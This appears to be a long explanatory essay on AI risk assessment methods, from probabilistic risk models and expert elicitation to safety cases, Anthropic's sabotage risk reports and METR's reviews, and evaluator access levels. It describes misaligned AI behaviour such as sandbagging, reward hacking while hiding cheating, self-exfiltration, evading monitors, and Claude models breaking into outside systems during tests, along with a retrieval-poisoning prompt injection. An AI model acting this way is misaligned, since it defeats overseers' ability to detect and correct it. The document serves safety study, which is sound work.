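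R-BED treats safeguards with similar caution. Suppose a nurse misses 10% of the model's errors and a clerk who checks separately misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of the errors get past both. If the clerk misses every error that the nurse misses, 10% get past both. Srivastava would use the range from 0 to 10% unless somebody had shown that the checks were independent.

Results from small trials should be treated with caution too. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, which looks like a 24-fold improvement. But comparing the low end of the estimate without the safeguard to the high end of the estimate with it shows only that the safeguard cuts harm by more than half.

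Detection alone isn't enough either. If staff notice a fraction d of failures, act in time on a fraction t of those, and prevent harm in a fraction c of those, the share that gets through is

1 − d × t × c

If a nurse notices 80% of misfiled letters, acts in time on 90% of those and secures an early appointment for 90% of the ones acted on, 35% of misfiled letters still don't lead to an early appointment. The hospital could measure d by planting dummy urgent letters in the routine pile. This resembles the seeded-error test that R-BED requires before human oversight counts as a safeguard.

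Srivastava's main worked example, also invented, is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A separate check on the company's server is supposed to block any refund over a limit. In 25 forced attempts, no such refund gets through, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%. The company had set the highest acceptable bound at 10% before testing, so the claim that the check works stays "unresolved". A later run of 60 attempts without a failure lowers the bound to 6%, which is enough for a small pilot. Srivastava abstains from estimating harm from the refund policy itself because there are no data on outcomes.

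Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. R-BED forbids full deployment while any claim linked to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. This rule seems workable for a refund agent, but applied strictly, it could keep almost any general-purpose model under restrictions indefinitely.

### Finding the chains for a general-purpose model

The hospital could draw its chain because it knew what the model was for. With a general-purpose model, the assessor has to find the chains first. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a method for finding them and provide a spreadsheet workbook to guide the assessor. They accept that a neural network, unlike a power grid, can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, so their chains mostly begin with what the model can do.

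Assessors search for hazards using a taxonomy with four branches. Capabilities are general abilities such as planning. Domain knowledge covers subjects such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the model act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed. Each branch divides into narrower aspects and then into individual hazards. The hazards listed are only examples, and assessors must add others for the system they are assessing.

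For each aspect, the assessor holds everything else fixed, supposes that this one reaches its highest plausible level, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers both competence and incompetence, since a model might reason well enough to devise an effective new scam, or badly enough to give disastrous advice to the operators of a nuclear plant. Deeper assessments also examine pairs of aspects, because knowledge of security flaws matters more in a model with access to other computers. Wisakanto and colleagues say listing every hazard is impossible. They prefer broad coverage, even if it gives "a mediocre answer to the right question".

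The assessor then traces a pathway from each hazard to a harm. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the system stores it, and an ordinary query later retrieves it. The system follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can work forwards from the system's ability to add documents or backwards from the leak. They also consider how harm might spread, for instance if many organisations use similar models that all fail in the same way.

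The likelihood of a whole pathway comes from its steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

The assessor applies each piece of evidence to the step it concerns. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use that figure as partial evidence for the step where an attacker does the same. For steps with no data, the assessor makes a judgement and records the reasons. Uncertainty builds up quickly along the chain. If the assessor can estimate each of three steps only to within a tenfold range, the result spans a factor of 1,000.

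Finally, the assessor chooses one of nine likelihood bands, mostly tenfold, and one of six severity bands. The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, jobs and other kinds of harm. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is part of it:

| Likelihood | 1–19 deaths | 20–699 deaths | 700–39,999 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
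| 10% or more | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The workbook's report card shows the highest level in each group of aspects and the highest level overall. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest well-justified estimate.

### Do the broad bands bring back the grid?

The grid's problems largely remain when a chain of causes with numbers is used, because the last step is still a grid. A 90% chance of 19 deaths, or about 17 expected deaths, gets level 4. A 2% chance of 20 deaths, or 0.4 expected deaths, gets level 5. The smaller risk gets the higher level even though the two accidents are almost equally severe.

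Range compression also recurs. Level 4 includes both a 1% chance of one death, which is 0.01 expected deaths, and a chance of almost 1 in 10,000 of nearly 3.5 million deaths, which is about 350 expected deaths. Some of this compression is deliberate, since the table gives extra weight to catastrophes, and Wall's objection to ranking by expected loss supports that choice. But a wish to avoid catastrophes can't explain why the 20th death matters so much.

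Taking the maximum creates further problems. A model with fifty pathways at level 6 gets the same headline as a model with one. Splitting a pathway can lower the headline. A 30% chance of 1,000 deaths is level 7, but if it is split into four separate routes at 7.5% each, every route is level 6. The headline also depends partly on how hard the assessors looked, because each extra scenario they consider is another chance to find a higher level and raise it.

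The tables also need checking. No likelihood band covers the range between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. One severity band equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion of damage, but the bands on either side equate each death with $10 million. At that rate, the figure would be $400 billion.

I would not call the framework proven, but it still improves on a bare grid because it records the reasoning behind its results. The workbook produces a count of scenarios in each cell and a log of every pathway, with its assumptions and evidence. A reader who doubts a level 5 can find the step that led to it and dispute that step.

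When Wisakanto and colleagues described the workbook, it was still an alpha version in its first user tests. They warn that assessments require a lot of time and expertise and may not be perfectly reproducible.

### Asking experts about AI-assisted cyberattacks

Some modellers skip the bands and keep the numbers. Cyberattacks are among the areas where they have got furthest, as *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the organisation SaferAI, built nine models of attacks, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each uses the same basic formula:

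yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability of success is the product of conditional probabilities, one for each step. The team first estimated each probability without useful AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security test problems up to a given difficulty. This method does not require knowing how the AI works, but it assumes that the test problems are a good guide to real attacks. The team found no suitable test for some skills, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

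Human experts provided the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a confidence level for up to 50 combinations of factor and difficulty. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew values from that expert's ranges.

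The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline it was supposed to build on. The average of the simulated totals was higher than at least three quarters of the results, so a minority of very high values must have raised it.

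For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, two quantities that are each 70% too low make the total about eleven times too low. The human and simulated estimates of how much AI increased the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

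AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the apparent reduction partly to simulated experts who thought AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower than the baseline's and so left out some of the largest losses. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

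One step accounted for most of the uncertainty in the hospital's chain. Here all four factors contributed about equally, so no single measurement would reduce the total uncertainty much.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Carpenter and colleagues make the strongest form of the objection that numbers like these give false precision. Probability theory assumes that the possible outcomes can be described and told apart. They argue that when nobody can list the outcomes, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. For example, a modeller could carefully add up the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack and still leave out a tenth that is worse than the others.

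Wisakanto and colleagues reply that they don't claim precision, since they use broad bands and record their assumptions. They add that for a possible catastrophe, even a probability that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude can justify action. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which a word such as "plausible" does not. They also contrast their method with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which AI developers usually strengthen safeguards. A threshold doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

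These replies are convincing for the listed pathways, but they don't justify the total, because upper bounds on those pathways don't add up to an upper bound for the whole system. A modeller could at least follow R-BED and enter an abstention for everything not on the list.

Carpenter and colleagues also want numbers, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. They cite a US government exercise in which insurers must estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind, so an insurer can work out which customers would claim. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to correct excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since some feared events look less likely once somebody has to write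 out every step.

The method is still at an early stage. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models are meant to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what that is. The paper's co-authors include Wisakanto and Murray, so the criticism comes partly from people who work on the method. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find that established techniques for analysing hazards have had comparatively little use on the most capable models. They sort the open problems into those where science has no agreed answer, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it.

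The hospital's problem is mostly of the last kind, because it could draw its chain of causes and start testing urgent letters this month. For general-purpose models, the science is unsettled, and Jackson and colleagues list how to validate a risk model at all among their open questions.

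## Can a written safety argument stand in for an estimate?

Most of the numbers in a risk model are informed guesses when the catastrophe has never happened. The companies that build the most capable AI models mainly use capability thresholds and safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Neither tool has to include a probability, which is part of their appeal when nobody can calculate one.

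### From thresholds to safety cases

To set a threshold, a developer picks a kind of harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and works out what abilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely. It then designs tests for those abilities and runs them on new models. A careful developer also sets an early warning level below the threshold, because the tests may miss some of what a model can do, and the next version may be much more capable. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early warning level for help with cyberattacks but not the threshold.

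Thresholds are based on a model's abilities rather than the likelihood of harm, and testers can investigate abilities without tracing the model's computation. But once a model crosses a threshold, somebody has to explain why using it is still acceptable. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" at that point. This would identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals (ones its developer did not intend) and explain how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic revised this policy in February 2026. According to the blog harshitrathod.pages.dev (2026), the new version puts more weight on overall risk than on yes-or-no thresholds, and Anthropic now reports regularly on the combined risk from all its models.

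The safety case comes from older industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began to require one from every offshore operator. A safety case breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller and smaller claims until there is evidence for each.

The hospital's main claim might be that the referral model is acceptably safe for sorting typed English letters about adults, provided that a nurse rereads the routine pile within two days. Three smaller claims would support it: the model rarely misses an urgent letter, the nurse catches most of the ones it misses, and a two-day delay seldom does harm. The evidence would be the test on 3,000 letters, a trial with dummy letters, and what clinicians know about the diseases. If the claim about delay is well supported, the model's failure rate matters much less, so the hospital can rest most of the argument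 on things people understand.

### "It cannot" and "it would not"

The referral model cannot delete a patient's records, because it only outputs a label and has no connection to the records. A technician can confirm this without knowing anything about the weights. It is much harder to support the claim that the model would not put an urgent letter in the routine pile, because that claim covers every letter the hospital might receive.

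A general-purpose model working as an agent on a company's servers may well have permission to delete things, so an argument from inability has to be about skill, for instance that the model is not good enough to carry out a long, harmful plan without anyone noticing. Testers can check this by giving it long tasks and seeing whether it fails. Even a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, but can't correct its mistakes, completes 50 steps in a row only about 8% of the time.

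Testers have no similar way to check what a model would choose to do if it had the skill. A model with harmless aims and a model that behaves well because it expects people to be watching may give the same answers in every test. An assessor who can't trace how a model arrives at its answers can't tell the two apart, so opacity weakens the argument that a model would not cause harm more than the argument that it cannot.

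Arguments from inability have gaps too. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might do better with more elaborate tools than the testers used.

The two arguments are also connected. Suppose an assessor starts with a probability q that a model has a hidden dangerous aim, and that an examination would expose such an aim with probability d. If a harmless model always passes, the probability of a hidden aim after a clean result is

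P(hidden aim | clean result) = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

With q at 10%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1% if d is 0.9, but only to about 5% if d is 0.5. If the model can hide its aims perfectly, d is zero and the probability stays at 10%. So a clean result is weak evidence that a model would not do harm unless there is strong evidence that it could not have fooled the examiners.

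### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic published a trial version of an affirmative case before its policy required one. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that the risk met a preset level. The report focused on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning misaligned actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low", but not completely negligible.

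METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the argument, in which Anthropic considered nine pathways by which sabotage could make a catastrophe more likely. Inside the company, the model might deliberately do weak safety research, sabotage particular projects, hide flaws in code for later models to exploit, poison those models' training data, or leak damaging information. It might also copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. Finally, it might sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

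Three general claims served as evidence against all nine pathways. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. It was also unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals across conversations. Anthropic (2025) said that this evidence was strongly reassuring about pathways that require long, reliable, undetected work, and less reassuring about the others.

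METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with the rating for each pathway. It accepted the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals, for reasons that follow from the model's opacity. Anthropic had argued that a model with a secret plan would have to work it out in the reasoning text it produces before an answer, where monitors could read it. METR replied that the habit of hiding a bad motive might be "instinctual", because training might have taught it to the model directly, with no need to write anything down.

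METR could describe how this might happen. During training, models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic trained Opus 4 against the reward hacks it caught. That could teach a model to stop cheating, or to cheat only where nobody would notice. Anthropic pointed out that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code, but METR did not think anyone knew what rates to expect from a model learning to hide its cheating.

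Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors had found the fault in a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. METR was not surprised by this, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The trials provided little evidence that the auditors would find something rare or subtle.

The argument from inability also had a gap, because Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. A model too weak to escape from the company might still do either if the company took few precautions, so a claim of inability depends on the company's defences as well as on the model.

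### Early 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied on experience with earlier models, an examination of the new model's behaviour (the "alignment assessment"), and the claim mentioned earlier that the model could not undermine that assessment. METR reviewed the report in March and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more.

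METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Later events showed that the strength of this kind of evidence depends on how well people have searched for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include this case, which the company found only in August. METR's statement was still accurate, because the incident happened in testing and not in public use.

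One risk covered in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was that a model might automate research and development in some field, with catastrophic results. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Opus 4.6 had become too capable for the existing tests to show a limit.

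In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before automating all of it.

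METR still agreed with the rating. By then it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic was becoming less confident too. In April, it rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

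### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the most detailed version of the argument so far. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It drops leaks from the list of pathways, which leaves eight. For harm that arises naturally along those pathways, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It divides the second kind into pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones.

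In simplified form, the expected harm from each is a product:

harm = P(the misalignment exists) × harm it would lead to × share that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic fills in the factors with words:

| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm before safeguards | Would safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | No reassurance offered | Somewhat likely |
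| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Judged together with harm | Low, allowing for the chance that it exists | Likely |

The evidence on known misalignment comes from incidents and tests. Anthropic found the behaviour concerning but thought the models were mostly trying too hard to finish their assigned tasks.

Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence against pervasive misalignment. Earlier models had similar training and did not show it. When researchers tried to produce it on purpose, the results were fairly obvious. Anthropic thinks the particular training given to the models under assessment is somewhat unlikely to have created it. The alignment assessment also did not find it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, but that argument is weaker because examiners have fewer chances to notice a model that misbehaves only in rare situations. Anthropic adds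 that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough.

The argument about safeguards is itself a chain. A model trying to do harm would probably make several attempts, some would happen where Anthropic monitors activity, the monitors would notice at least one, and staff would then act in time. Suppose a fraction m of attempts happens in monitored places and monitors notice a fraction d of those. If k attempts are independent, then

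P(monitors notice at least one) = 1 − (1 − m × d)ᵏ

With invented values of 0.8 for m and 0.5 for d, ten attempts give a 99% chance of detection, but a single attempt gives only 40%. This is a good reason to treat irreversible harm separately, as Anthropic does, because it can be done in a single attempt. The chance for ten attempts also falls to 40% if the model has learned where the monitors are and m drops to 0.1.

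For this reason, the most important claim in the report is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If that claim is wrong, a clean assessment and the good record of earlier models are weaker evidence, and the monitors catch less. The claims could therefore all fail together, even though they look separate. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes, evaluation awareness, and sudden changes as models grow.

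Some of the evidence for this claim has weakened. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists episodes covered in the August report, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and training that exposed models' written reasoning to considerable "grading pressure". Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good makes the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

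To cover everything outside the table, Anthropic also argues that it has thought carefully enough about the pathways to be confident that any it left out contribute little risk, and that anyone who deliberately built a dangerous aim into a model would find it hard to avoid detection. The argument about missing pathways is weak because the list of eight pathways, like the list of nine cyberattacks in the previous section, can't show how dangerous an omitted one would be.

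Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The two ratings are evidently close. In June, the document that introduced Mythos 5 rated the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Two months later, a "low" rating covered the same model. Anthropic had learned more about how its models could behave in the meantime, though Mythos 5 itself had not become more dangerous.

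### A correct rating from an inadequate method

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper study might have found more evidence on either side.

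A risk assessment method that misses dangerous models can still rate safe ones correctly. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic's ratings repeatedly without learning whether Anthropic would have noticed a dangerous model. METR's reviews are useful because they assess the reasoning separately from the rating. A reader who saw only the ratings would find steady agreement, while the reviews describe arguments that were becoming harder to sustain.

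An argument from inability also becomes outdated as models improve. When Anthropic published the pilot report, its conclusions covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which the company had already released. In that report, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not work reliably for more than tens of minutes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects that last several weeks. These measures differ, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but the claimed inability had moved from tens of minutes to weeks in about eight months.

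Tests have to become harder as fast as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to show their remaining limits. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) put the catastrophic risk from July's models at low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause catastrophic harm, it must argue that the model would not do so or that the developer would catch it, the arguments that METR finds least convincing.

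### Other developers

OpenAI relies more on thresholds. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sets "high" and "critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "high" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development as well. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "high" in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. This approach is sensible for an opaque model because doubt about its abilities leads to stronger safeguards instead of a longer argument. It works less well for misalignment, because that version of the framework listed sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research and set no thresholds for them.

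Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case review before release when a model reaches one of its thresholds. For misalignment, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company tried an argument based only on inability in 2025. They built five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't do severe harm by secretly working against its developer, and none of the models they tested reached a concerning level. This argument is simpler than Anthropic's because it needs no claim about a model's goals. But it would no longer hold once a model passed the tests, whereas Anthropic would still have some evidence about the model's behaviour and its safeguards.

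Companies that write their own arguments may also mean different things by "low". Readers have a better chance of comparing companies when one outside organisation assesses them all, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This pilot assessed misalignment risk from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, focusing on agents that might run without the company's control.

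### Is it worth writing the argument down?

The best reason to write a safety case is that other people can challenge it claim by claim, which they could not do with a colour on a grid. When METR reviewed the pilot report, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Bowman and colleagues say that the exercise also led Anthropic to change its threat models and some of its training.

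However, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and so missed a serious design fault that a careful analysis should have caught. Nancy Leveson, who helped to develop STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias, and recommends that analysts look for ways a system could be unsafe instead.

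AI developers face the same temptation and also have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic counted a missing survey response as a "no", a mistake that favoured its conclusion, although one mistake is hardly proof of bias. Outside review helps to correct for bias. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but isn't independent, because the report assesses Claude models.

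A safety case also doesn't reveal how likely it is to be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about reassurances that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. The overall risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 0.1% and has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is 0.09% + 0.5%, or about 0.6%, nearly six times the figure in the argument. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken, so a developer that makes the rest of the argument more precise hardly changes the total.

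Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can check such arguments properly yet. AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or falsified, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has only learned to pass them. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it.

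Developers could make their claims easier to prove wrong. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about new models before testing them and specify which evidence its conclusion depends on, so that readers would know what result should change it. It also suggested testing the monitors on models trained to misbehave. A developer could test the whole assessment process in a similar way, by giving its assessors a mixture of ordinary and secretly sabotaged models and counting how many of the sabotaged ones they rated "low". The sabotaged models would have much subtler faults than those in the earlier trials.

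## What do developers know that evaluators do not?

METR could question Anthropic's arguments in detail because Anthropic let it read documents that the public never saw. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's claims about its risk. Nobody can follow the model's computation, and the developer also has records that the evaluator may not see. More access can make up for the missing records, but it doesn't make the computation any easier to follow.

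### What the developer holds

The hospital tested the referral model on 3,000 letters, found no dangerous failures and put the upper limit for such failures at about 200 a year. The supplier already has information that could greatly raise or lower that figure.

Training data is the simplest case. Suppose 2,000 of the test letters came from an archive that the supplier also used for training. The model may have learned the labels of those letters, so only the other 1,000 count as a test, and the upper limit rises to 600 failures a year.

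Internal tests matter because the supplier can choose which ones to show. A model that fails on one letter in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 letters without a failure. If the supplier ran five such tests and published only the best, the chance that the published test shows no failures would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and an evaluator could not tell from the result that the other four tests had been run.

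Usage logs show how many times a system has been used, which a list of complaints does not. Suppose other hospitals have put two million letters through the model and reported 40 urgent ones that it missed. If staff at those hospitals rechecked every letter, the upper limit for this hospital falls from 200 failures a year to about five. If they didn't, the 40 includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

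An incident report may identify the cause of a failure. Suppose a patient waited too long because the model ignored the second page of the letter. If one urgent letter in 200 mentions the alarming symptom only on page two, that defect alone would cause about 100 failures a year at a hospital that receives 20,000 urgent letters annually. The hospital's own test had roughly a one in five chance of missing the defect.

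A specialist with access to the weights can search for failures directly, which mostly affects the estimate of the worst case. Unreleased models hardly matter to the hospital unless the supplier is about to replace the version the hospital tested, but they matter a great deal when assessing the most capable systems. A developer's staff may use a new model for months before the public hears of it, so an estimate based on released models can be out of date.

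### Levels of access

The standard account of what an evaluator can do with each kind of permission comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish five levels:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Submit letters and count the mistakes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as probabilities | See how close each letter came to the cut-off |
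| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model without copying its weights | Search for wording that flips the label, on the supplier's computers |
| White-box | Do the same with a full copy | Run the search on the hospital's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Check whether test letters were in the training data |

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, not a higher level of it. An evaluator could have the weights and know nothing about the training, or read every training document without being able to query the model.

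Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone are not enough to evaluate a model. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses tend to miss rare failures, such as a backdoor, where a model misbehaves only when a hidden trigger phrase appears. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

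An evaluator who can only send queries also can't test a model separately from the software around it. Suppose the referral network misreads one letter in 100, and a keyword filter catches nine out of ten of its mistakes. A black-box test finds one failure in 1,000. If the filter can't read scanned letters, the failure rate on those is ten times higher, and the evaluator couldn't tell that from the test result.

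An evaluator who has the model's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the output. For a 300-word letter in which each word has ten possible substitutes, testing each substitution on its own takes 3,000 queries, and testing every pair takes about 4.5 million. One gradient calculation approximately ranks all 3,000 individual substitutions, so the evaluator can start with the most promising.

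White-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. If a chatbot refuses to discuss weapons, an evaluator can train the refusals away and test how much information about weapons it can give. This helps evaluators estimate the harm if somebody stole the weights, because a thief could also train the refusals away.

Casper and colleagues argue mostly from what the techniques make possible, and do not measure how many more dangers an evaluator finds at each level of access. A 2025 auditing experiment is consistent with their argument, but it involved just four teams. The only team without access to the weights and training data was also the only one to miss a planted objective. Casper and colleagues also make the more modest point, which is hard to dispute, that an audit result means little unless the auditor says what access it had.

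### What queries do well

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the best reply. They agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient but defend it as the minimum every auditor should have. They also think that full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

Their main argument is that a model's observed behaviour is more conclusive evidence than its training data. When the referral model labels an urgent letter as routine, nobody can deny that the model did it. A biased set of training letters is less conclusive, because the finished model may not have picked up the bias. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, so an auditor can run the same test on competing products and repeat it after every update. These tests cost less than a study of the weights, and they reveal no source code or patient records.

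Cen and Alur accept that such tests reveal nothing about what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more access an auditor needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Whoever wants to overturn the presumption bears the burden of proof.

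Whether the hospital presumes the model is safe or unsafe can matter more than the test. Suppose it accepts a failure rate of up to one in 1,000, an average of three failures in 3,000 letters, and requires evidence at the usual 5% level to overturn its presumption. If it presumes the model is unsafe, the supplier needs a test with no failures, because a model exactly at the limit would have at most one failure about 20% of the time. If it presumes the model is safe, the evaluator can object only after seven failures, because a model at the limit would have six or more about 8% of the time. With one to six failures, the model passes if it was presumed safe and fails if it was presumed unsafe.

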